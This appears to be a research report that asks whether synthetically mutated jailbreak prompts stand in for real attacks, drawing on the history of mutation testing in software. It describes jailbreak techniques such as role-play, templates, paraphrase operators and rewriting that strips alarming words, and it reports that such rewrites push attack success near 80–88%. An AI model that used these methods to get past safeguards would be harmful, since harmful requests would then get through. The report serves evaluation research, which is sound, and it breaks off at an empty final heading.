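# Does synthetically mutated adversarial data reveal the failures that real attacks would cause?

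## How mutation testing works and what it corresponds to in testing language models

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, by hand or by machine, to find its failures. An attack on a language model is usually a written request for something harmful, worded so that the model might answer it. Good attacks take people a long time to write, so testers often collect a few dozen or a few hundred harmful requests and use a set of rules or a second language model to rewrite each one many times. Then they count how often the attacks succeed. The rewritten requests are synthetic, since nobody outside the test sent them, and a system that withstands them may not withstand the people who attack it after release.

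Mutation testing is an older version of the same shortcut, used in software engineering. Engineers plant small artificial faults in a program and check whether the program's tests catch them. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971, and collects more than 390 papers on it up to 2009. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google and Meta have since reported using it successfully. Engineers have long disputed whether planted faults can stand in for real ones, and much of that dispute also applies to rewritten attacks.

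### A function with three mutants

Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, an example from *Lecture 2*, a set of notes for a software engineering class:

```
min(a, b):
    if a < b: return a
    return b
```

A test for this function is an input together with the answer it should produce. Suppose the programmer has written only one test, which requires the answer 1 for the inputs 1 and 2. The function passes, but it would also pass a test that checked nothing. To find out how good the test is, an engineer makes copies of the function, called mutants, puts one small artificial fault in each, and runs the test on them. A rule for making mutants, such as "swap a comparison sign" or "delete a statement", is called a mutation operator. A test detects (engineers usually say "kills") a mutant when the mutant gives a different output from the original.

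Reversing the comparison, so that the function returns a when a is greater than b, makes the inputs 1 and 2 produce 2 instead of 1. The test fails, which means it has detected the mutant. Deleting the comparison, so that the function always returns b, also produces 2, so the test detects that mutant too. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal" affects which branch runs only when a equals b, and then both branches return the same number. No input can reveal this change. A mutant whose code differs from the original but whose behaviour is the same is called an equivalent mutant.

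| Test input | Right answer | Comparison reversed | Always returns b | "≤" in place of "<" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 (detected) | 2 (detected) | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 2 (detected) | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The inputs 2 and 1 don't expose the mutant that always returns b, because b is the right answer for those inputs. Offutt's *A Practical System for Mutation Testing* distinguishes a fault, which is a wrong statement in the code, from a failure, which is wrong behaviour visible from outside the program. A test turns a fault into a failure only if it reaches the faulty statement, puts the program into a wrong state there, and carries that state through to the output. A test can run every line of a program and still not turn a fault into a failure.

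The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that a set of tests detects. The single test on 1 and 2 detects both of them, so it scores 100%. If the engineer leaves the equivalent mutant in the count, the same test scores 2/3, or 67%, and somebody may waste time looking for a test to detect the remaining mutant when none can exist. Both ratios are used. Jia and Harman divide by all the planted faults when they introduce the score, but only by the non-equivalent ones when they define it.

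Removing the equivalent mutants is hard because, for most interesting programming languages, no general method can decide whether a program and a nearby variant are equivalent. The inventors of mutation testing, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), showed in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that this also rules out an automatic procedure that always produces a test set able to separate a program from every nearby program that behaves differently. If such a procedure existed, anyone could decide whether two such programs are equivalent by running both on the test set and checking whether they agree. Language models have not solved the problem. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, found that most of the mutants a model declared equivalent were not.

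In practice, engineers approximate the score. Wang and colleagues have language models write mutants, using real past bugs as examples. They discard duplicates and mutants that do not compile, then divide the number of mutants detected by the number left. They keep equivalent mutants in the count because they say there are few of them. For the three mutants above, that formula would give 67%, so the approximation depends on equivalent mutants being rare.

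### The two assumptions

Nobody can plant every possible fault. Offutt counts 44 mutants for a Fortran version of this small function, and those cover only simple changes to single statements. Two assumptions are supposed to justify leaving out the rest. Jia and Harman attribute both to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978).

One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers tend to write programs that are close to correct, so a few small edits would repair most of the faults they leave. The other is the coupling effect. In the 1978 wording, test data that tells a correct program apart from every program with only simple errors "is so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors". The same paper's abstract limits this claim to "many cases". Coupling has since come to mean that tests that detect simple artificial faults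 also detect a given real fault.

Budd and colleagues explained how the assumptions are used to argue that a program is correct. Let P be a program that gives the right answer on every input in a test set D. Let Φ be the set of all programs close to P, and suppose that every program in Φ that behaves differently from P also disagrees with P on some input in D. If the programmer was competent, then either P is correct or Φ contains a correct program Q. Because Q is correct, it agrees with P on all of D, so it cannot be one of the programs that behave differently from P. P therefore behaves exactly like Q and is also correct. Φ is usually enormous, but the coupling assumption allows the engineer to replace it with a small set of mutants and hope that tests which distinguish these mutants from P will do the same for every program in Φ that behaves differently from P.

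The same authors proved that this works for certain restricted kinds of program, but they also built a case in which it fails. In their example, a program reads four yes-or-no conditions and acts on whether conditions 1 and 3 have the same answer. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs, those with an even number of yeses, are enough to detect all its mutants. A program that compares conditions 2 and 4 instead behaves identically on those eight inputs but differently on "no, no, yes, no". A programmer who used conditions 1 and 3 when the correct pair was 2 and 4 would therefore get a perfect mutation score for a wrong program.

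Coupling is therefore an empirical matter. Jia and Harman describe experiments by Offutt in which tests written to detect single-change mutants also detected over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. This result is encouraging, but it relates artificial faults to other artificial faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues examined real bugs that developers had fixed and found coupling for 73% of them.

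### Two ways to carry the method over to language models

Engineers can apply mutation testing to AI systems with every term keeping its software meaning. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) studied systems in which several language models pass a user's request between them and call outside tools, for instance to change an airline seat. They planted faults in the workflow definitions, such as a deleted handoff or a lifted ban on one tool, and made 1,084 mutants of ten workflows. The best of three ordinary test suites detected 72% of the mutants by changes in how the models coordinated, and 56% by forbidden tool calls. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that research that alters prompts tests the model's robustness instead.

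When prompts are rewritten to test a language model, the original harmful request is the seed prompt, and each variant that a rule or a language model makes from it is a mutated prompt. A safeguard is anything that should stop a harmful request, whether the model's own refusal or a separate filter. A real attack is an attempt by a person outside the test to make a deployed system cause harm. These can be matched with the parts of mutation testing in two ways, which this report calls the stand-in reading, where mutated prompts stand in for real attacks, and the search reading, where they are test inputs used to search a model for failures.

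| Mutation testing | Stand-in reading | Search reading |
|---|---|---|
| Program under test | No clean counterpart | The model |
| Set of tests | The safeguard | The mutated prompts |
| Mutant | A mutated prompt | None: nobody alters the model |
| Real fault | A real attack | A weakness that leads to harmful answers |
| Equivalent mutant | A rewrite that no longer asks for harm | None: a harmless rewrite is just an invalid test |
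| Mutation score | Share of still-harmful rewrites that the safeguard stops | None: testers count confirmed failures |
| Coupling | Safeguards that stop the rewrites also stop real attacks | Not needed to establish a failure |

Under the stand-in reading, the questions are how well the safeguard catches attacks and whether its performance on rewrites helps predict its performance on real attacks. This reading needs its own coupling claim, which the software results cannot supply. The analogy is also looser than the table suggests, because a mutant is a damaged copy of something correct, while a seed prompt is already harmful. The seed prompt is more like a known bug that the tester uses to generate more bugs.

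Before an engineer scores a set of tests, the correct program has to pass them, because a test that rejected every program would detect every mutant. Similarly, a safeguard that refused every request would stop every attack. Counting successful attacks on a language model involves no equivalent check, so testers have to confirm separately that ordinary requests get through.

Under the search reading, mutation testing looks for any input that makes the model fail. This is closer to fuzzing, in which engineers feed a program many automatically varied inputs to see whether any of them break it. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. They took 97 harmful prompts from a public benchmark and applied seven mutation operators, including swapping words for near-synonyms, paraphrasing, and replacing the social group that a request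 mentions. After filtering, they sent the remaining 1,836 mutated prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A failure meant that the model refused the original prompt but complied with the mutated one. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 failures, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them.

### The judge and the attack success rate

In the software example a machine can compare two outputs and report that they differ. Nobody can detect harm that way, so a test of a language model needs a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as having produced a harmful answer, under a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the pieces a notation. Write P for a seed prompt, τ for the rewriting, L for the system, and J for the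 judge, which returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With n seed prompts and one attempt at each,

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ).

The judge gets the seed prompt along with the answer so that it can check whether the answer fulfils the request in the seed. In the stand-in reading, this number is one minus the mutation score if the judge makes no mistakes and every rewrite is still a harmful request.

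An attack success rate depends on how many attempts are made per seed. Language models answer with some randomness, so a prompt that fails now may succeed on the next try. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 0.01, that is 1% with one attempt and 98% with 392. When testers make several attempts per seed, they commonly count the seed as a success if any attempt worked, so an "attack" in "attack success rate" then means all the attempts at one goal. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and measured a success rate of 83% by this rule. An earlier study, with its own judge and one attempt per prompt, had reported 31% for the same model.

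### Where the analogy breaks

Running tests does not change a software fault, and the programmer who introduced it was trying to write correct code, not to evade detection. An attacker, by contrast, reads a language model's refusal and tries something else.

According to the competent programmer hypothesis, programmers try to write the correct program and come close, so small mutants are plausible stand-ins for bugs. The hypothesis doesn't justify treating mutated prompts as stand-ins for real attacks, because attackers want a harmful answer and nothing keeps their wording close to a tester's seed prompt.

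The tests also differ. Moshood and colleagues generated all their prompts without looking at the models' responses, so they used a fixed attack set, one that is prepared in advance and does not change in response to the system under test. They contrast this with methods in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each answer. An attacker that does this, whether human or machine, is called an adaptive attacker. Software testing has no real equivalent, because bugs do not change in response to tests.

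Testing for faults and testing for attacks also call for opposite treatment of randomness. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and used the majority result, which is sensible for finding out whether a fault shows up reliably. But a majority result can hide a success for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

### Four uses of mutated prompts

Just and colleagues list five ways researchers use mutants, from comparing test suites to locating faults, and observe that all five rely on the assumption that mutants are a valid substitute for real faults. By contrast, how closely mutated prompts must resemble real attacks depends on what the tester uses them for.

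If a rewritten prompt still asks for harm and the model's answer supplies it, that one case establishes that the model can fail, whether or not a real attacker would have chosen those words. The 19 confirmed cases from Moshood and colleagues contradicted six of the nine published safety claims that the team could test by looking for refusals, and that result holds however odd the prompts were. A search that finds no failures proves much less about the model.

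To compare systems, or one model before and after a change, the prompts must put them in the right order, even if they don't mirror reality in every detail. The test conditions must also match, and often they don't. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers had drawn 392 answers per prompt and let another model pick the most promising one for the judge. For the second, they had drawn only one answer per prompt. The difference in success rates therefore cannot show which method is better.

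A developer can also use mutated prompts to repair a model, by training it to refuse the rewrites that got through. Software engineers do something similar when they write a new test to catch a mutant that escaped their existing ones. The model has to learn to refuse attacks with different wording too, but the prompts don't need to appear in the training data as often as they would in real traffic.

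Estimating how often harm will occur is the most demanding use of mutated prompts. An attack success rate is an average over the prompts the tester chose, and that choice can change it a lot. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of paraphrased requests and 10% of requests framed as fiction. A test set with nine paraphrases for every fictional request yields a rate of 1.9%. If real attackers use fiction four times out of five and paraphrase otherwise, their success rate against the same model is 8.2%. Moshood and colleagues could have kept 11,081 rewrites or 205, depending on how different from one another they required the prompts to be. They chose a threshold that kept 1,849, before a last filter removed 13. This is a reasonable way to get a varied test set of manageable size, but it doesn't reflect how often anyone sends such requests. A forecast of total harm also needs the number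 of attempts people will make and the damage each harmful answer does, and neither figure can come from the prompts.

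## The view that mutated attacks can stand in for real ones

Engineers plant artificial faults mainly because real ones are hard to get. A real fault is usually found only after it causes a failure, which somebody then has to notice and record. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, point out that even programs with known real faults often have too few of them for a statistical comparison.

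Just and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched the histories of five Java programs. They found 1,179 changes that developers had labelled as bug fixes. They got the code to compile for 836 of these, and for 437 of those they found a test that failed on the old code because of the bug and passed on the new code. They could separate the fix from unrelated changes in only 357 cases, so they lost 70% of the recorded fixes. The count also excludes bugs that nobody recorded. They cite earlier research showing that developers don't log every bug, and that a developer's experience affects whether a fix can be traced back to a bug report.

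Researchers have mostly responded to the shortage of real faults by using artificial ones. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) covers a method that spreads random test inputs widely across the range of possible inputs. By the end of 2017, more than 55 studies of this method had used artificial faults, and only 12 had found real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar shortage of real faults in neural networks.

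By contrast, an engineer can make thousands of mutants in one run, and anyone who applies the same operators to the same program will get the same mutants. Andrews and colleagues count this reproducibility as an advantage over faults that experts invent, because other researchers cannot repeat an expert's judgement about what looks realistic.

### Different code, same behaviour

Mutants rarely match real faults, which typically involve more code, according to research cited in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021). People who defend mutants reply that the mismatch doesn't matter if the same tests catch both.

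Suppose a programmer writing a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b, forgets the line with the comparison, so the function always returns b. A mutation operator that replaces the condition "a < b" with "false" produces different code that also always returns b, so every test that catches the mutant will catch the bug.

*Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) applies this idea to security flaws and gives a way to measure it. Let F₁ be the set of tests that fail on the mutant and F₂ the set that fail on the real flaw. Then

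similarity = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / √(|F₁| × |F₂|).

The result is 1 if exactly the same tests fail on both and 0 if no test fails on both. A mutant "mimics" a flaw only if the similarity is 1. In the earlier example, the three tests have inputs 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 5 and 5. The mutant with the reversed comparison fails the first two, and the bug that always returns b fails only the first, so their similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A programmer who had only the test on 2 and 1 would catch this mutant and miss the bug. The measure also depends on which tests exist, since two versions that fail the same tests might still differ on an untested input.

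If this reasoning carries over to language models, a mutated prompt can stand in for a real attack without reading like one, as long as the same safeguards stop both.

### How easily tests catch each kind of fault

Andrews and colleagues compared mutants with real faults in Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency. Other researchers had collected 38 real faults in it, which developers had corrected during testing and use. Andrews and colleagues generated 11,379 mutants and ran every tenth one. They then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585 and measured the share of mutants and the share of real faults that each set caught. The median share was 75% for mutants and 76% for real faults.

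They also used seven much smaller programs in which other people had planted faults by hand, as realistically as they could. In these programs the test sets caught mutants more often than hand-planted faults, by 22 percentage points on average. A single test from the pool had on average a 14% chance of catching a real fault in Space, but only a 3.5% chance of catching a hand-planted fault in the smaller programs. Selection explains part of the difference. The team that assembled the hand-planted faults had discarded about 38% of its original collection because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch.

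This result helps the case for mutated prompts, because the obvious alternative is to ask experts to write attacks that seem realistic. The people who planted faults by hand were aiming for realism, but the faults that remained after selection still made the tests look worse at catching real faults than they were.

Only one of the eight programs, Space, had real faults, though, and similar averages don't establish that test sets that catch more mutants also catch more real faults. Across the 5,000 test sets for Space, the share of mutants caught ranged from 65% to 82%, and the share of real faults from 53% to 97%. Just and colleagues note that Namin and Kakarla repeated the work with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two shares for Space.

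### Whether tests that expose real bugs also catch mutants

For each of the 357 bugs, Just and colleagues reconstructed the point at which a developer adds a test for a newly discovered bug. They prepared two sets of tests that differed by one test. The first set passed on the buggy code, so it missed the bug. The second contained a new or strengthened test that failed because of the bug. Some bugs had several such tests, which gave 480 pairs of test sets.

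They then planted mutants in the repaired code, about 230,000 across the whole study, and ran both test sets on them. They counted a bug as coupled to a mutant if the test that exposed the bug also detected a mutant the first set had missed. Because the two sets differ by only one test, this comparison largely avoids the objection that bigger test suites catch more bugs and more mutants anyway.

The added test raised the mutation score in 362 of the 480 pairs (75%), but raised statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests run, in only 222 (46%). Where coverage stayed the same, the mutation score rose in 59% of the pairs. The mutation score therefore reflected many improvements that coverage did not. These increases were often small, however, with the added test detecting an average of two extra mutants where coverage did not rise.

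Of the 357 bugs, 262 (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant. This is the best-known figure in favour of mutants. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) still cites the study as evidence that artificial faults are a useful proxy with known limits.

The experiment checks coupling in reverse, though. Just and colleagues began with a test known to catch the real bug and looked for mutants it also caught, rather than beginning with tests that catch mutants. A developer who set out to catch one of those mutants might write a different test and miss the bug, as with the inputs 2 and 1 above. The experiment also has no comparison group of added tests that expose no bug, so we can't know how often any new test would have caught an extra mutant or two.

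Petrović and colleagues studied mutation testing at Google, on a much larger scale. Two of the four authors, René Just and Gordon Fraser, had also worked on the 2014 study. Google's system plants faults in code that a developer has just changed and shows the developer some of those that the existing tests miss, at most one per line and seven per file. The system had generated 14.7 million mutants since 2014. In files where developers had seen more mutants, they later changed more test code, and the tests missed fewer new mutants.

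Those 14.7 million mutants show how developers respond to mutation testing, but not whether it would have prevented real bugs. To test this, Petrović and colleagues separately examined 1,502 recently fixed bugs that developers had marked as high priority. For each bug, they generated every mutant their system could make in the affected lines, both just before and just after the fix, for a total of almost 400,000. They looked for mutants that the tests missed before the fix but that the test accompanying the fix detected. If the system had been running, it could have used such a mutant to show the developer a gap in the tests where the bug was.

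They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%. The existing tests already ran the code, so a coverage report would not have shown the gap. The result probably holds even though Google's system normally makes only one mutant per line, because in more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests caught either all of them or none.

A warning might still not have prevented the bug, because the developer would have had to take it seriously and write a test that caught the bug as well as the mutant. Petrović and colleagues also tested the code as it stood just before the fix, which may differ from the code in which the bug first appeared. But they found almost the same share as the 2014 study, using different programs and four programming languages instead of one, so the 73% is unlikely to be peculiar to that study's five Java projects.

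### The faults that mutants missed

In the 2014 study, Just and colleagues manually examined each of the 95 bugs that were not coupled to any mutant. They judged that better mutation operators could have produced mutants coupled to 32 of them, and that no obvious operator would have helped with the other 63. They report these shares as 10% and 17% of all the bugs, but the counts give 9% and 18%.

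Most of the 32 bugs needed a stronger version of an existing operator. For example, the tool could delete many kinds of statement but not those that end a function or leave a loop, and 12 bugs came from missing statements like these. In another six, the programmer had passed the right values to a function in the wrong order. Seven bugs needed a new operator, such as one that leaves out a step for cleaning up text before displaying it.

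The 63 that remained were of several kinds:

| Kind of real bug | Number | Why the mutants did not represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete algorithm | 37 | The fix rewrote or reworked the method |
| Code that should not have been there | 7 | Standard operators do not invent extra special cases |
| Call to a related but wrong function | 5 | Trying every alternative would make far too many mutants |
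| Missing use of a check that exists elsewhere | 4 | Other tests already caught every mutant of that check |
| Numerical error | 4 | The bug appears only with unusual values |
| Breach of a rule that the program or a library relies on | 3 | Small edits do not generally break such rules |
| One specific wrong value | 3 | Operators substitute standard values, such as 0 |

One subtle numerical error came from a programmer who tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This works in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer rounds the product of two extremely small numbers down to zero, so the check can report a zero when neither number is zero.

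Petrović and colleagues found a similar pattern when they inspected 50 of the 459 Google bugs that were not coupled to a mutant. Stronger operators might have helped with 14 and new operators with 13, while no obvious operator existed for 23. If those 50 are typical, no obvious operator existed for about 14% of all the bugs in the Google check, close to the share in the 2014 study. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing can help check whether a programmer implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether the programmer chose the right one.

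Some of these gaps remain because closing them could produce too many mutants. Petrović and colleagues mention operators that swap one name in the code for another, which can bring mutants closer to real bugs but can also quadruple their number. Google avoids these operators because developers start to ignore mutants when they see too many pointless ones.

The software results partly support using mutated prompts in place of real attacks. Small edits represented a large majority of real bugs, including many that looked quite different from the edits, but they were poor substitutes for bugs that arose because the programmer had the wrong approach altogether. By analogy, rewritten versions of known requests might represent many variations on familiar attacks but miss attacks based on a new idea.

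### The same case for language models

Real attacks are at least as hard to collect as real bugs. Before release, a model has no outside users to attack it. After release, the developer learns about a successful attack only if somebody detects or reports it, and by then the model's answer may already have done harm. Testers can generate mutated prompts before release and in any quantity. They can also send the same prompts to several models, or to one model before and after a change, which they can't arrange with real attackers. And they can test for harms so rare in ordinary use that a sample of real conversations might contain no examples.

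In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used mutated prompts to compare eight released models. The benchmark is a project of MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared tests for AI systems. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. The benchmark has 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The team sent every seed prompt to each model in its plain form and again after rewriting it with known kinds of attack, using the same settings and automatic judge. They implemented twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, because the judge could not handle the other.

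The main result is what they call the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers to attacks.

This paired design has the same appeal as the paired test sets in the 2014 software study. Each pair makes the same underlying request and only the wording differs, so a difference in the results is easier to attribute to the attack. A model that answers many harmful requests even when people ask plainly has a safety problem, but comparing its results on plain and rewritten requests avoids attributing that problem to the attacks.

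Across all the models, harmful answers rose from 11.08% for plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The increase was largest for two kinds of harm that the models had rarely assisted with when asked plainly:

| Kind of harm | Harmful answers, plain prompts | Harmful answers, attacks | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
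| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Each figure for plain prompts comes from 192 answers (24 seed prompts given to eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes amounts to three harmful answers. Someone who tested only plain requests could easily have concluded that the models were safe in this area. The best argument for mutated prompts in the benchmark is that they exposed weaknesses in the areas where developers would least want to wait for a real incident.

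The attacks are also arguably more realistic than simple paraphrases, because Maple and colleagues took them all from published research, practitioner reports and community submissions. They sorted attacks into eight categories by how they work and included at least one from each. Some worked much better than others, with role-play and template attacks producing harmful answers 35.7% of the time.

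A test can cover every category of harm without matching what attackers do. The team gave each kind of harm the same number of seed prompts, regardless of how often people ask for it. They chose seed prompts that at least two of twelve models had answered harmfully in an earlier trial but that most had handled safely, which left room for an attack to make a difference. For each attack, they picked the settings that worked best on three trial models. These choices suit a test that has to reveal differences between models, but they make the percentages a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed.

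The automatic judge is another source of doubt. When the team compared it with human labels, it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. If it had flagged safe answers that often in the benchmark, the measured rate of harmful answers would have been at least 37.9% even if every answer were safe, but the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must therefore have flagged safe answers less often in the benchmark than in the comparison with human labels, so the published error rates cannot be used to correct the results.

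Maple and colleagues recommend against treating the rates as precise, and they grade each model relative to a fixed reference model. This removes errors that affect all models equally, but not errors that depend on how a particular model writes its answers. Three of the eight models gave fewer harmful answers to attacks than to plain prompts. These models may have resisted the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. A model can also learn to refuse anything in the form of a familiar jailbreak, which would improve its score but might not protect it against new forms of attack.

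The benchmark contains no attacks by real outsiders on deployed systems, so a good score cannot show that a model will withstand them. An experiment closer to the 2014 study would start with a real attack that got past a safeguard. The developers would change the safeguard to stop that attack, then test the old and new versions on prompts rewritten by someone who didn't know about the attack. If the new version stopped rewrites that the old one had let through, the real attack would be coupled to those rewrites in the same sense as the 262 software bugs. Repeating this for several hundred attacks would give a figure to compare with the 73%.

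### Real posts and their machine-written versions

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) directly compared real and synthetic text in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They tested whether a language model would stop when asked to do a harmless task, such as translating or summarising, on a harmful passage. A language model wrote most of the passages, so they had to check whether synthetic text had affected the results.

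Chu and colleagues took 200 harmful posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and had language models without safety training rewrite them while keeping the meaning as close as possible. An automatic classifier judged that 184 of the rewritten posts were still harmful. The researchers then gave nine models these 184 posts and their originals, and counted how many of nine tasks led each model to produce harmful text. Qwen3 averaged 4.91 tasks with the original posts and 4.97 with the rewritten ones, while GPT-5.2 averaged 3.27 and 3.20. The difference was at most 0.1 of a task for any model, and the researchers found no significant differences.

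This is good evidence that rewriting a harmful post need not change how models treat it on average. It is weaker evidence about individual posts, because a model could respond differently to many pairs and still have the same average. It also excludes the 16 posts whose rewritten versions the classifier no longer labeled harmful.

It is much weaker evidence about attacks. The people who wrote the posts were addressing other people on a message board and weren't trying to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers supplied the harmless task and kept it the same for both versions. The model had to recognise harmful content, which the rewriting was designed to preserve. In an attack, the harmful request can stay the same from one attempt to the next, and whether it succeeds depends on how the attacker disguises it. Researchers rewrite prompts because two prompts that ask for the same thing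 can get opposite responses.

Each synthetic post also started from a real post, so the comparison can't show whether a language model working from a tester's seed prompts would produce the attacks that people actually use. In discussing their main results, Chu and colleagues note that real requests may differ from theirs in tone, length, framing and intent, and say that they weren't trying to estimate how often such cases occur in practice.

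## The view that mutated attacks give a false picture

Most attack tests start from requests written for testing, not from real posts, and the variants keep any flaws in those seed prompts.

Critics argue that widely used seed prompts look too harmful because they contain alarming words. Developers train models to refuse requests that contain such words, so a model can get an excellent score while remaining poor at recognising harmful requests. Similarly, if an engineer planted a thousand faults in a program and marked each one with the comment "fault here", a tool that searched for the comment would find them all but would be useless for finding real bugs.

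### What is in the seed collections

The main evidence comes from *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), which examines two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and the standard set in HarmBench (200 requests). Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite these two collections or the main ones derived from them.

Golchin and Wetter looked at the most frequent words and short phrases in the two collections. They found that openly incriminating language, such as "steal" or "without getting caught", was unusually common, and they argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write this way. Their displays of the 40 most frequent phrases don't show how many requests contain any of them. But *Behind the Mask* (2025), which introduces a set of requests with better-hidden purposes, also describes AdvBench's prompts as generally direct about their harmful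 intent.

They then checked for repetition by using a language model to turn each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and comparing every pair of lists on a scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of AdvBench entries had a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% did at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench entries were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its entries were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of a mathematics sample of the same size.

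The mathematics comparison is somewhat harsh, because AdvBench requests are short instructions that often begin the same way, while the mathematics problems tell different stories with different numbers. The 11% also understates how many different requests AdvBench contains. An entry counts as unique only if no other entry comes close to it, so two near-identical requests both drop out even though one is worth keeping. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates, at a threshold of 0.9, they had 207 left. AdvBench therefore contains closer to 200 different requests than 520, although *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as 520 distinct behaviours.

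Duplicates make a good result look more certain than it is. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. For 207 prompts, the same calculation gives 1.4%.

Rewriting makes the problem worse, since it produces families of related prompts on purpose. Kaur gives a standard approximation for how many independent prompts such a collection is worth:

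effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. A tester who makes 25 variants of each of 520 seeds has 13,000 prompts. If the correlation is only 0.1, they are worth about 3,800 independent ones, and however many variants the tester adds, the effective number cannot exceed 5,200. Even this assumes that the seeds are independent of one another, which AdvBench's are not.

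Tests with other names also use these seeds. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), another public collection, 18% of the requests come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related data set. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) uses all 520 AdvBench prompts as seeds for a set of mutation operators.

### Why a model might react to the wording

Models can learn to refuse wording that merely accompanies harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models learn to associate refusal with the text that remains after the explicitly harmful words are removed from a harmful training example, as well as with the harmful words themselves. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they wrongly refused were closer to this remaining text than the ones they accepted.

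Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how individual words affect refusals. They took 130 harmful prompts that all eight of their openly available models had answered, and added one alarming word that had nothing to do with the request. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a more detailed test of one model, refusals rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on the word's position, even in cases where the model could reliably pick out the word that didn't belong when asked in a separate conversation.

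Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless requests that the models had refused. Replacing one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations reduced refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. They conclude that safety tests should control for vocabulary, because refusal rates depend partly on the words in the prompts.

### The same requests without the alarming wording

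Golchin and Wetter tested whether this matters for scores on the public collections. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request to remove the alarming wording while keeping its purpose, then sent the originals and the rewrites to ten models. They included a third collection, StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the rewrites, and left out 25 of its requests because they came directly from AdvBench.

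| Collection | Requests used | Mean attack success, original wording | Mean attack success, first rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

These figures come from one rewrite per request, so they don't depend on repeated attempts. All ten models did far worse on the rewrites. Even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did best on the rewritten AdvBench requests, gave harmful answers to 79.71% of them.

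Results on the original requests also did not reliably predict which models would do better on the rewrites. On AdvBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the lowest attack success rate on the original requests (0%) but had the highest on the rewrites (95.65%). On HarmBench, GPT-4o went from a tie for the lowest rate (0.5%) to the highest (89%). Ten models are too few to establish a general pattern, but someone who had used the original requests to choose the safest model could have chosen the one most vulnerable to the rewrites.

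### How much of the argument survives

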